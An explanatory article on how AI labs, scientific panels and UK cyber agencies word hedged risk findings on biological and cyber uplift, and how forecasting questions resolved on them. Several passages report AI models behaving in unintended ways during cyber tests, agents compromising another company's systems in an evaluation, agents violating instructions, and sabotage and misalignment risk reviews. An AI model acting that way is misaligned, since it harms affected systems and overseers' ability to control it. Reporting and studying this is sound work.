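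Whether a developer writes "cannot be ruled out" also depends on how sure it wants to be. A model from the invented set that passes the sharp test still has a 0.6% chance of giving uplift, since 5 of the 815 cleared models do. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance would say it had ruled out uplift, while one that tolerates only 0.1% would say it couldn't. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, calls this standard "practical certainty" and expects its scientists to agree on the level with the officials who will use their advice. When an assessment falls short of that level, the scientists must either express the uncertainty in numbers or report that they "cannot conclude". If an AI developer tightened its standard between two reports, "cannot be ruled out" could appear for the first time without any change in the models.

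### No evidence of uplift

"We found no evidence of uplift" and "we cannot rule out uplift" can both be true of one study. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group, so this result gives no evidence of uplift. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. On this measure, the trial can't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of success.

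The two statements refer to opposite ends of the interval. Researchers have evidence of uplift if the bottom of the interval is above 1, the value for no effect. They can rule out uplift of a given size if the top is below that size. If the size of concern is a twofold improvement, all four combinations can occur. The second interval below is from the trial, and the others are invented.

| Interval for the ratio | Evidence of uplift? | Twofold uplift ruled out? |
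|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.3 | no | yes |
| 0.2 to 2.8 | no | no |
| 1.2 to 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 1.5 to 4.0 | yes | no |

Small studies have wide intervals, so both statements can easily be true. If 6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 2, more than three times as many as this one had. A developer with a smaller trial could truthfully put either the reassuring or the cautious sentence in its summary. A question about whether the developer will find evidence of uplift and another about whether it will rule out uplift could both resolve no on the same report.

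### Giving the phrases a number anyway

EFSA argues that when scientists describe uncertainty only in words, the officials who read them have to estimate the probability themselves, because any decision implies an estimate. The scientists are better placed to make it, since they know the evidence. EFSA also thinks that experts with at least some relevant evidence can give a probability for any well-defined question, or a range if a single figure seems too exact. Someone could extend this argument to forecasting. A resolver has to interpret "may" somehow, and using the 40% or 50% that a typical reader takes it to mean would at least apply the same number for everyone.

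EFSA's argument is a good reason to ask the developer for a probability, but a much weaker reason for a resolver to invent one, because the resolver doesn't know the evidence as well as the developer's staff do. A survey of readers measures what probability they take the word to mean, and the battery experiments suggest that this can be several times the probability the speaker had in mind. The IPCC recognizes in its guidance that 50% isn't a neutral way to express ignorance either.

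When EFSA's scientists can't quantify the uncertainty, they must report that the probability is unknown and avoid words such as "likely" and "unlikely" that would suggest they had an estimate. EFSA's advice to communicators gives the example of a contaminant in animal feed. Its experts "could not reach a conclusion" on the risk to cattle, ducks and several other animals "because of a lack of data". A resolver who read that as a 50% risk to ducks would attribute to the experts a judgment they had declined to make.

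A forecaster can read the same safety report, consider how good the test was, and settle on 15% as her own estimate, but the resolver has to report what the source asserted, which may not include a probability. If the source defines its phrases, the resolver can sometimes use those definitions to answer a question about likelihood. Under the definitions in the 2007 Iran estimate, "we cannot rule out" is enough to answer no to a question about whether the agencies considered an event more likely than not, while "may" leaves that question unanswered.

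## How do AI risk assessments word their findings?

OpenAI and Anthropic usually report whether a new model has reached a danger threshold (a written description of a harmful capability) rather than estimating how likely an attack is. Often the company has decided only how it will act and has left open whether the model has the capability, even though the finding can look like a plain yes or no. Scientific panels on AI tend to write "may" and "could". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a published likelihood scale, but some of its most relevant sentences contain no term from that scale.

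### Treating a model as dangerous

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for a user. OpenAI gave it a precautionary classification, meaning that it treated the model as if it had crossed a danger threshold without concluding that it had. The threshold, "High" biological capability, was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" and activate the matching safeguards.

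OpenAI described its evidence and decision here but took no position on whether the model could help a novice. The word "definitive" is consistent with anything from a slight suspicion to a strong case just short of proof, so a resolver can't derive a probability from the sentence.

Developers have good reasons to act before they are sure. OpenAI warns in the same card that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompting or further training could bring out abilities the testers missed. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not release a model classified as High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for the higher "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. A classification is therefore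 partly a management decision, and a company could conceivably change one without learning anything new about the model.

OpenAI used similar wording in September 2026 for the biological capabilities of a much stronger model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but adds that laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion. OpenAI relied mainly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds taken from human experts' scores.

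| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reported that Astra passed three of the four thresholds. It counted refusals as correct answers, since a model that declines a question may still know the answer. Without that adjustment, Astra passed only two. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests in the table may now be too easy to be informative, and Astra passed both. Erring towards caution in these ways is sensible when deciding on safeguards, but it makes "three out of four" a poor guide to the chance that a novice would succeed with Astra's help.

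The card's wording also changes between passages. In the opening summary of its capability findings, OpenAI wrote that it had determined Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed discussion it wrote that it was "treating" Astra as High. A resolver who read only the summary would record a finding about the model rather than the precaution described later. The detailed passage seems the better guide because OpenAI explains its reasoning there.

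OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology, after Astra scored below provisional thresholds on four other tests. OpenAI admits that most of these thresholds were difficult to set. On AI self-improvement, it wrote more plainly that Astra "does not reach" the High threshold. Anyone resolving a question that asked only whether Astra had reached a "High or Critical" level would have to interpret several kinds of statement from the same document.

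### Thresholds that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A model needs these safeguards if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 but "could not rule out the need" for it.

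The safeguards alone were weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, because Anthropic had decided after releasing its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to put stricter protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them, and to start improving them early. The test results were better evidence. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

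Anthropic was more definite about other findings. It determined that Opus 4 did not require the even stricter ASL-4 safeguards and wrote that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had not approached the ASL-3 thresholds. Only the finding about Opus 4 and ASL-3 remained open, because Anthropic was still evaluating the model and might return to the earlier safeguards. A question about its final conclusion therefore could not have resolved on the day of release.

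By October 2026, Anthropic had new names for its thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is higher and concerns the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. In its summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and has determined that none of them reaches CB-2. More than a year after Opus 4, the company still says that it treats models as meeting the lower threshold, but it states outright that they do not reach the higher one.

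Some of those negatives depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic first found that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2. Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most of Anthropic's tests, so Anthropic concluded that it doesn't reach CB-2 either. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 in this area with automated tests only, without human experts, and again reasoned that a model weaker than others below the threshold must be below it too. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but an error about the strongest model would carry over to the conclusions about all the weaker ones. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger on some tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better on one part of one test than two models that Anthropic considers more capable in this area.

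Anthropic determined that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, does not reach CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed, but they worded their conclusion as a probability, calling it "unlikely" that the model crosses the threshold. They were concerned that the result depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had not asked an outside organization to check its chemical and biological findings. They published no probability range for "unlikely" either.

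Resolvers cannot reliably infer any of these findings from a model's safeguards. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader protections than Sonnet 5.5, including limits on some biology research, but says that neither model reaches CB-2.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

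Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." When OpenAI released the model on September 3, it dropped "we believe", and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". A question about whether OpenAI would report a model with Critical cyber capability would have resolved no with a deadline at the end of August and yes with a deadline a week later.

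OpenAI's August wording was followed by a positive finding. One case doesn't show that "cannot rule out" usually leads to one, and with Opus 4 Anthropic explicitly allowed for the opposite result. OpenAI's September description of its earlier assessment is more useful to a question writer: it said it had assessed that Astra "might reach" the Critical level. OpenAI evidently considered "cannot rule out" and "might" close enough to use interchangeably, so a question that resolved differently for each would have relied on a distinction OpenAI did not make.

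OpenAI's rating is easier to establish than the capability behind it. To support the rating, the company reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws and, in expert-led tests, found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. These results are strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and a resolver who applied the definition herself might not consider a browser and an operating system enough. OpenAI presumably had more evidence than it published.

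AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the two models on a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

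In an accompanying blog post, the institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is weaker than independently finding that the models meet the threshold, because the test used one simulated network and the threshold refers to many real systems. If a question requires a government body to "confirm" a company's rating, its writer should decide beforehand whether such support is enough.

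### What counts as "low" risk

Some company reports estimate a level of risk instead of checking a threshold. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting in ways the company did not intend and so contributing to a later catastrophe.

"Very low" is not on the American, British or IPCC likelihood scales, and the IPCC uses it only as a confidence level. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage. That explanation replaces "very low" with another undefined expression. A reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and for a catastrophe that difference matters far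 more than the one between "very low" and "low".

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". It said recently disclosed incidents, in which models had behaved in unintended ways during cybersecurity tests, "made us less certain". An IPCC author could have kept the likelihood the same and lowered only her confidence in it. Anthropic used one word for both, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change reflects a more dangerous model and how much a weaker argument for safety.

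Anthropic's step still makes sense, because doubt about a very small probability estimate usually raises it. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, then decides there is a one-in-ten chance that its analysis is wrong and the true figure is 2%. Its overall estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%, nearly three times as high. Anthropic's labels don't show how far its own estimate moved.

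METR reviewed the new claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A resolver could therefore count the review as an endorsement if the question asked about the level of risk, or as a rejection if it asked about the quality of the report.

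Companies can also reword a report after publishing it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems automating research in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic's revisions to the public report to match the changes METR had anticipated "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". The criteria for a question that depends on a phrase need to identify the document's version as well as its title.

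### How scientific panels write about novices

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members drawn from every region and resembles the IPCC in some respects. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel wrote that advanced technical abilities "may allow novice private actors to use AI in malicious ways" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It listed fraud, cybersecurity, disinformation and biotechnology among the possible areas of misuse. The executive summary uses "may", "could" and "likely" without defining them or providing a likelihood scale.

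The panel uses "may" for different kinds of uncertainty in that summary. In the sentence about novices, the word refers to what people could do in the future. Elsewhere, the panel uses it for something that has already happened, writing that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings. The panel also doesn't specify in the sentence about novices how much help they would receive, and the activities it covers are so different that one probability could hardly apply to all of them. A resolver could use that sentence to show that the panel raised the possibility of misuse by novices, but little more.

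When the UN released the panel's report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). This is a rule-out finding, and it would be true even if the probability of catastrophe were tiny. The panel similarly wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, but added in the same sentence that evidence is accumulating of agents already violating them. A resolver who classified the sentence by its opening words would miss this positive finding.

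Vague wording may help such large groups agree, as it probably helped Kent's board. The panel's members affirm that they broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led. Its advisory panel has representatives nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The UN panel expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, so it has time to adopt a scale.

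### Likelihood and uplift in British cyber assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied the UK's Probability Yardstick to AI since at least January 2024. It wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that, up to 2025, less-skilled attackers "will almost certainly benefit from significant capability uplifts" in simple operations such as targeted phishing. This sentence is unusually helpful to a resolver because it specifies who gains, in what activity and by when, with separate terms for the likelihood and size of the gain. On the yardstick, "almost certain" means about 95% or more.

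NCSC also published a table of expected uplift over two years for three groups of attackers. These are its entries for the most and least skilled groups.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
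| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift |

A key below the table ranks the sizes from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", then "uplift", then "significant uplift". Plain "uplift" is therefore larger than "moderate uplift", though most readers would probably guess that it covers all the others or falls below "moderate". The key gives only the order, so "uplift" could mean that an attacker becomes 20% or 200% more effective. "From low base" is a useful addition because a novice whose chance of success rises from 1% to 5% is five times as likely to succeed but will still usually fail.

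Nearly all the table's entries give a size but no likelihood. The exception is "realistic possibility of uplift", which gives a likelihood of about 40% to just under 50% but no clear size, unless "uplift" is used as the key defines it. The table also seems to conflict with the text in one place. NCSC wrote that any limited uplift in malicious software and related areas would "highly likely" be restricted to attackers who were already capable, yet the table gives the least skilled group moderate uplift in malicious software. A question about whether NCSC expected novices to gain in this area could resolve either way, depending on whether the resolver consulted the text or the table.

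The next assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025 without a table of this kind. NCSC judged it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of AI models to sell AI tools as a service. It then wrote, without a likelihood term, that this "will uplift (from a low base)" novice criminals and other less-skilled attackers. The uplift depends on the skilled criminals' actions, to which NCSC gave a chance of about 80–90%. A resolver who read only the sentence about uplift would treat it as certain.

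NCSC also judged that advanced attacks fully automated from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, which means a probability of about 25–35%. It added, without a hedge, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". OpenAI now rates Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step, and it has reported that AI agents compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. NCSC did not supply the definitions needed to decide whether either counts as a fully automated, advanced attack. If such an attack occurs by 2027, the unhedged sentence will be wrong, though "unlikely" may still have been a fair estimate.

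Journalists and others can change a calibrated term when they paraphrase it. In June 2026, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the centre's latest assessment in a speech. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known flaws in older technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, kept "highly likely". A summary by the defence think tank RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, uses "will likely", which lowers the range from about 80–90% to about 55–75%. An article on Newswav, a news site, uses only "will". A question that accepted "credible media reports" as evidence of NCSC's judgment could therefore have three different answers.

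The table below sorts the main statements by what they assert. Only the British assessments use a likelihood scale, and it defines terms for likelihood but not for the size of uplift.

| Source and subject | Phrase | Type of assertion | Does a likelihood scale apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, biology | "treat this launch as High capability" | precautionary classification | no |
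| OpenAI, Astra, biology | "precautionarily treated as High" | precautionary classification | no |
| OpenAI, Astra, cyber, August 2026 | "cannot rule out" | rule-out finding | no |
| OpenAI, Astra, cyber, September 2026 | "meets our Critical threshold" | finding that a model reaches a threshold | no |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | "could not rule out the need" | rule-out finding, used to justify a precaution | no |
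| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5, higher thresholds | "does not reach" | finding that a model is below a threshold | no |
| Bowman and colleagues, unintended actions | "very low, but not fully negligible" | level of risk | no |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, novices | "may allow" | possibility, with no odds or size | no |
| NCSC, novices, 2024 | "almost certainly", "significant capability uplifts" | likelihood and size of uplift | yes, for the likelihood |
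| NCSC, novices, 2025 | "will uplift (from a low base)" | unhedged prediction that depends on a "highly likely" event | only to the event it depends on |
| ITPro, quoting NCSC's chief executive, 2026 | "highly likely" | likelihood | yes |

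## What happened when forecasting questions depended on hedged findings?

Forecasters have already bet on some of these statements, and resolvers have disagreed about what the statements settled. After Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards, one question writer on Manifold counted the announcement as a yes. A second was about to do the same but held back when a trader objected, and a third decided "not yet". OpenAI's precautionary classifications caused similar trouble for a survey question, and by then OpenAI had also abolished the category the question named.

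### A score that no longer existed

Late in 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey about the coming year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30 and January 20. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "pre-mitigation" means before OpenAI adds safeguards.

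The terms came from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had a scorecard with four levels from Low to Critical. OpenAI's CBRN rating was Medium when the survey opened. A model could reach High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel kind of threat or helped "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat.

The median forecast was 30%. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so general scepticism about AI doesn't explain the low number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, read the reasons some respondents gave. Many of them doubted that models could develop truly novel threats, but developing such threats was only one of the two routes to High. Some may also have expected OpenAI to play down any increase in risk.

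In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version tracks "Biological and Chemical capabilities", cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has no CBRN category. On May 8, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. They expected the same for a question about persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tracked. Two related questions had already resolved yes, because OpenAI had given models the required ratings before it changed the framework.

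Early in 2026, Epoch AI published the final results together with the survey's organizers. The CBRN question had become a yes.

| Category | Level in the question | Median forecast | Status in May 2025 | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | yes | yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | yes | yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | expected to be ambiguous | yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | expected to be ambiguous | N/A |

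Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters underestimated how much language models could help non-experts. It quotes the old definition of High and adds that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, "seems to have met this bar".

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on December 11, said the company was treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry. But it also said that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that they "remain on the cusp" of being able to, which means they could not do so yet. The test results in the card were mixed. Every model tested beat the median expert's 22.1% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but all of them fell short of the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

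OpenAI had used the same phrase earlier in 2025 about its deep research tool, writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that such help would cross its High threshold. Binksmith and colleagues quoted this passage in May without suggesting that it amounted to a High rating. By December, OpenAI was using the phrase alongside a decision to treat the model as High. It had changed its policy for handling the uncertainty, though its stated finding about novices had barely changed.

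### Yes or annulment?

To resolve the question as yes, someone had to match its wording with a rather different set of facts.

| Wording of the question | What OpenAI had published by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| "reported by OpenAI" | system cards for its main models |
| "pre-mitigation score" | a decision to treat the launch as High, in place of a score |
| "High or higher" | a level with the same name and a revised definition |
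| "CBRN" | a category limited to biological and chemical capabilities |

There is a reasonable case for resolving the question as yes. It was about OpenAI's reports, and OpenAI had publicly put its models in the High group and activated the corresponding safeguards. The revised definition, meaningful help for a novice, is close to the second way to qualify under the old one. Dropping the nuclear and radiological parts matters little, because a biological threat would have been enough under the old definition too. Someone who forecast 5% because they thought OpenAI would never admit to a High model was wrong about what OpenAI would do, and annulling the question would have spared them any penalty. The organizers' change of mind also misled few people, because the survey had closed in January and nobody could have revised an answer after reading the May update.

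The case for annulment begins with that update. Binksmith and colleagues explained how they would handle the new framework before they knew which outcome their decision would favor, so their interpretation deserves more trust than one chosen after the result was known. They also knew in May that OpenAI had replaced one category and dropped the other, yet they still expected both questions to be ambiguous, and nothing about the category changed between then and December.

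GPT-5.2 is also an odd reason to change the answer. If a precautionary classification counts as a High score, the answer had been yes since July, when OpenAI applied one to ChatGPT agent. If it doesn't count, GPT-5.2 gives no new reason to answer yes, because OpenAI described the evidence for it in much the same words as the evidence for ChatGPT agent.

To resolve the question as yes, the resolver therefore has to accept the new category as a continuation of the old one and also count a precaution as a score. A resolver who accepted only the continuation would have to resolve it as no. Annulment requires only the judgment that the old category no longer existed, which the organizers had already made in public. Annulment seems the better answer based on the wording, though a yes is probably closer to what the survey was meant to track.

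Lifland, who wrote the May update with two co-authors, was in charge of the resolution decisions. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he explains that he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. This is a sensible safeguard against self-interest, but it doesn't help with a question whose terms no longer match the facts.

The choice also affected what people learned from the survey. Epoch AI's summary lists CBRN risk and company revenue as the most notable things forecasters underestimated. A forecaster at the 30% median gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. If the question had resolved no, the same forecasters would have looked sensibly cautious, and if it had been annulled, the survey would not have measured their judgment of biological risk. Even with the yes resolution, a single event that forecasters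 gave a 30% chance is weak evidence that they made a mistake.

### The copy on Metaculus

The organizers also put their questions on public platforms. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) had nine forecasters, a combined forecast of 40% and a scheduled resolution date of January 1, 2026. In July 2026, more than six months after the deadline, Metaculus still showed no outcome, and the forecast stood at 10%. The persuasion question had no outcome either, and the categories in both questions had changed. The model autonomy question, which OpenAI answered under the old framework, had resolved yes.

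The forecasts are weak evidence of expert opinion because so few people took part, but they show how widely readers of the same sentence can differ. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, lists the same CBRN question at 65%. Forecasters who expected OpenAI to keep treating its models as High could defend either number, depending on whether they thought a precautionary High classification would count.

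A later question solves only part of the problem. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) uses the new category, "Biological and Chemical", and asks for the date of the first High report. In October 2025, its only forecaster was still predicting April 2026, although OpenAI had been treating models as High, as a precaution, since July. The forecaster either had missed this or did not count it as a report that a model had "achieved" the level.

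### Several answers to one announcement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, created the Manifold question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. He used Anthropic's original definition of ASL-3, which covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show "low-level autonomous capabilities". He would resolve the question using his own best judgment, giving heavy weight to Anthropic's statements.

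The question resolved yes on May 23, 2025. One trader had objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The trader understood the question to be about a model with ASL-3 capabilities, and Anthropic had announced only ASL-3 safety measures. Mowshowitz replied that if Anthropic had to deploy the precautions, "that makes it ASL-3".

Mowshowitz's reply relies too heavily on the precautions, since Anthropic had begun preparing them before Opus 4. He could have argued better from his own definition of low-level autonomy, which was enough to tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks to carry out on its own, expecting this to be worthwhile. Opus 4 arguably met that standard as a programming assistant, regardless of how much it could help someone make a bioweapon, so the yes answer may have been right for a reason he did not give.

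Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had a stricter rule, which required Anthropic or its leaders to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that a system was ASL-3. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, the question's creator planned to resolve it yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader pointed to the same sentence about Opus 4, and the creator agreed it was significant hedging and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination.

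The words "without hedging" prevented a mistake here, but only because a trader read the announcement closely and spoke up in time. The wording also left forecasters unsure what would count. After Anthropic's announcement, the market's price was 89% at one point and 37% at another.

A third Manifold question asked whether Anthropic's first ASL-3 model would qualify through misuse risk or through autonomy. Its resolution depended on a "clear public disclosure" that Anthropic had trained a model and found it to qualify. Anthropic reorganized its policy after the question opened, a difficulty the AI Digest survey also had with OpenAI. At the start of May 2025, three weeks before Opus 4 made the change relevant, the question's creator explained which of the new thresholds corresponded to the old autonomy category.

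The creator found Opus 4 "a bit dicey" and decided that it did not qualify yet. In November, Anthropic wrote in the section on CBRN risks of its Claude Opus 4.5 report that "we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". The creator thought this model qualified much more clearly and planned to resolve for misuse after 24 hours if nobody argued otherwise. This wording is firmer than the earlier one, in which Anthropic reported that it had not made a determination. But the new determination was about safeguards, so a strict reader could still say that Anthropic had not found the model to have the capability. The creator admitted that Anthropic's reports were "fairly confusing" on this point.

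The ambiguity did not affect the outcome of Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3*, which resolved on November 24. Its listed answers were quarters of the year, ending with the first quarter of 2025, and "Other". "Other" was correct whether the first qualifying model was Opus 4 or Opus 4.5. If the listed dates had distinguished the two models, the creator would have had to choose between them.

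### Waiting for a plain statement

Other question writers have tried to avoid hedges by requiring explicit wording. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, which runs until the end of 2029, asks about people with a high-school education. It resolves yes if one of several named sources "explicitly states" that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts to create CBRN threats. The sources include the British and American AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report.

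The word "explicitly" would rule out the UN panel's sentence that AI "may allow" novices to use it maliciously, even if the panel were on the list. It would also rule out a forecast that AI will lower barriers. "Materially" is harder to apply because the criteria give no figure. If an institute reported that AI had raised novices' chance of success from 5% to 7%, a relative increase of 40%, it might or might not consider the change material. A smaller weakness, which a sensible resolver would overlook, is that the list names a "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", while the background notes on the same question use the body's current name, the AI Security Institute.

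The explicit statement is only one of five ways the question can resolve yes. Another is a study in a prestigious venue with "extensive evidence" that at least two models give non-experts uplift. The study of novices solving biology problems at computers might qualify if such a venue published it, but the criteria don't specify whether solving problems on a screen counts as creating a threat. The question can also resolve yes if a new regulation or export control cites the danger from non-experts as a justification. Governments can regulate a danger before anyone has demonstrated it, just as OpenAI can add safeguards to a model it isn't sure about. A precaution could therefore resolve the question yes even if no one has shown that AI provides the "significant uplift" in its title. This means the question's price of 70%, which comes from only six traders, isn't an estimate of the probability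 that AI will provide that uplift.

Relying on company reports raises a similar problem. Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* requires a model to "meaningfully improve" what non-experts can do, and acting as "a somewhat better search engine" isn't enough. The creator will use the laboratories' own reports, or independent reports if the laboratories seem untrustworthy. OpenAI's threshold also includes the word "meaningfully", and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 met it. If a laboratory seems trustworthy but doesn't give a definite answer, the creator has no basis for resolving the question.

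When a trader asked about vague announcements, the creator of *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* gave examples. A statement that a model had an "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be too vague. An announcement that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of bioterrorism would probably be enough, and the creator considered an ASL-3 or High rating roughly equivalent to this. That was a fair assumption if companies assigned those ratings only after the experiments had succeeded. But Anthropic and OpenAI later applied the safeguards before determining whether their models had the capability, so the ratings were weaker evidence than the announcement in the example.

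### "Far easier" access to pandemic agents

The Manifold question *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to* was about pandemic agents and had unusually careful rules. Its creator, who disclosed working for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, started from two early 2024 studies. RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI's results were not significant either, but OpenAI interpreted them to mean that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability" to find information about biological threats.

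The question would resolve yes if a similar report found that people with a model got "far easier access" than people without one, where access meant a theoretical plan that experts considered workable. It would resolve no if the report showed "little change" from the earlier conclusions, and N/A if no similar report appeared. OpenAI's earlier conclusion was itself hedged with "may", so another "may" of the same kind would count as little change and resolve the question no.

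The rules don't cover results between "little change" and "far easier". One trader argued that a statistically significant advantage should be enough. The trader cited OpenAI's report on its o1 models, in which expert judges preferred o1-preview's answers to human experts' answers for accuracy 72% of the time. But a statistically significant advantage can be small, and the judges compared the model's answers with answers from people who weren't using a model for help.

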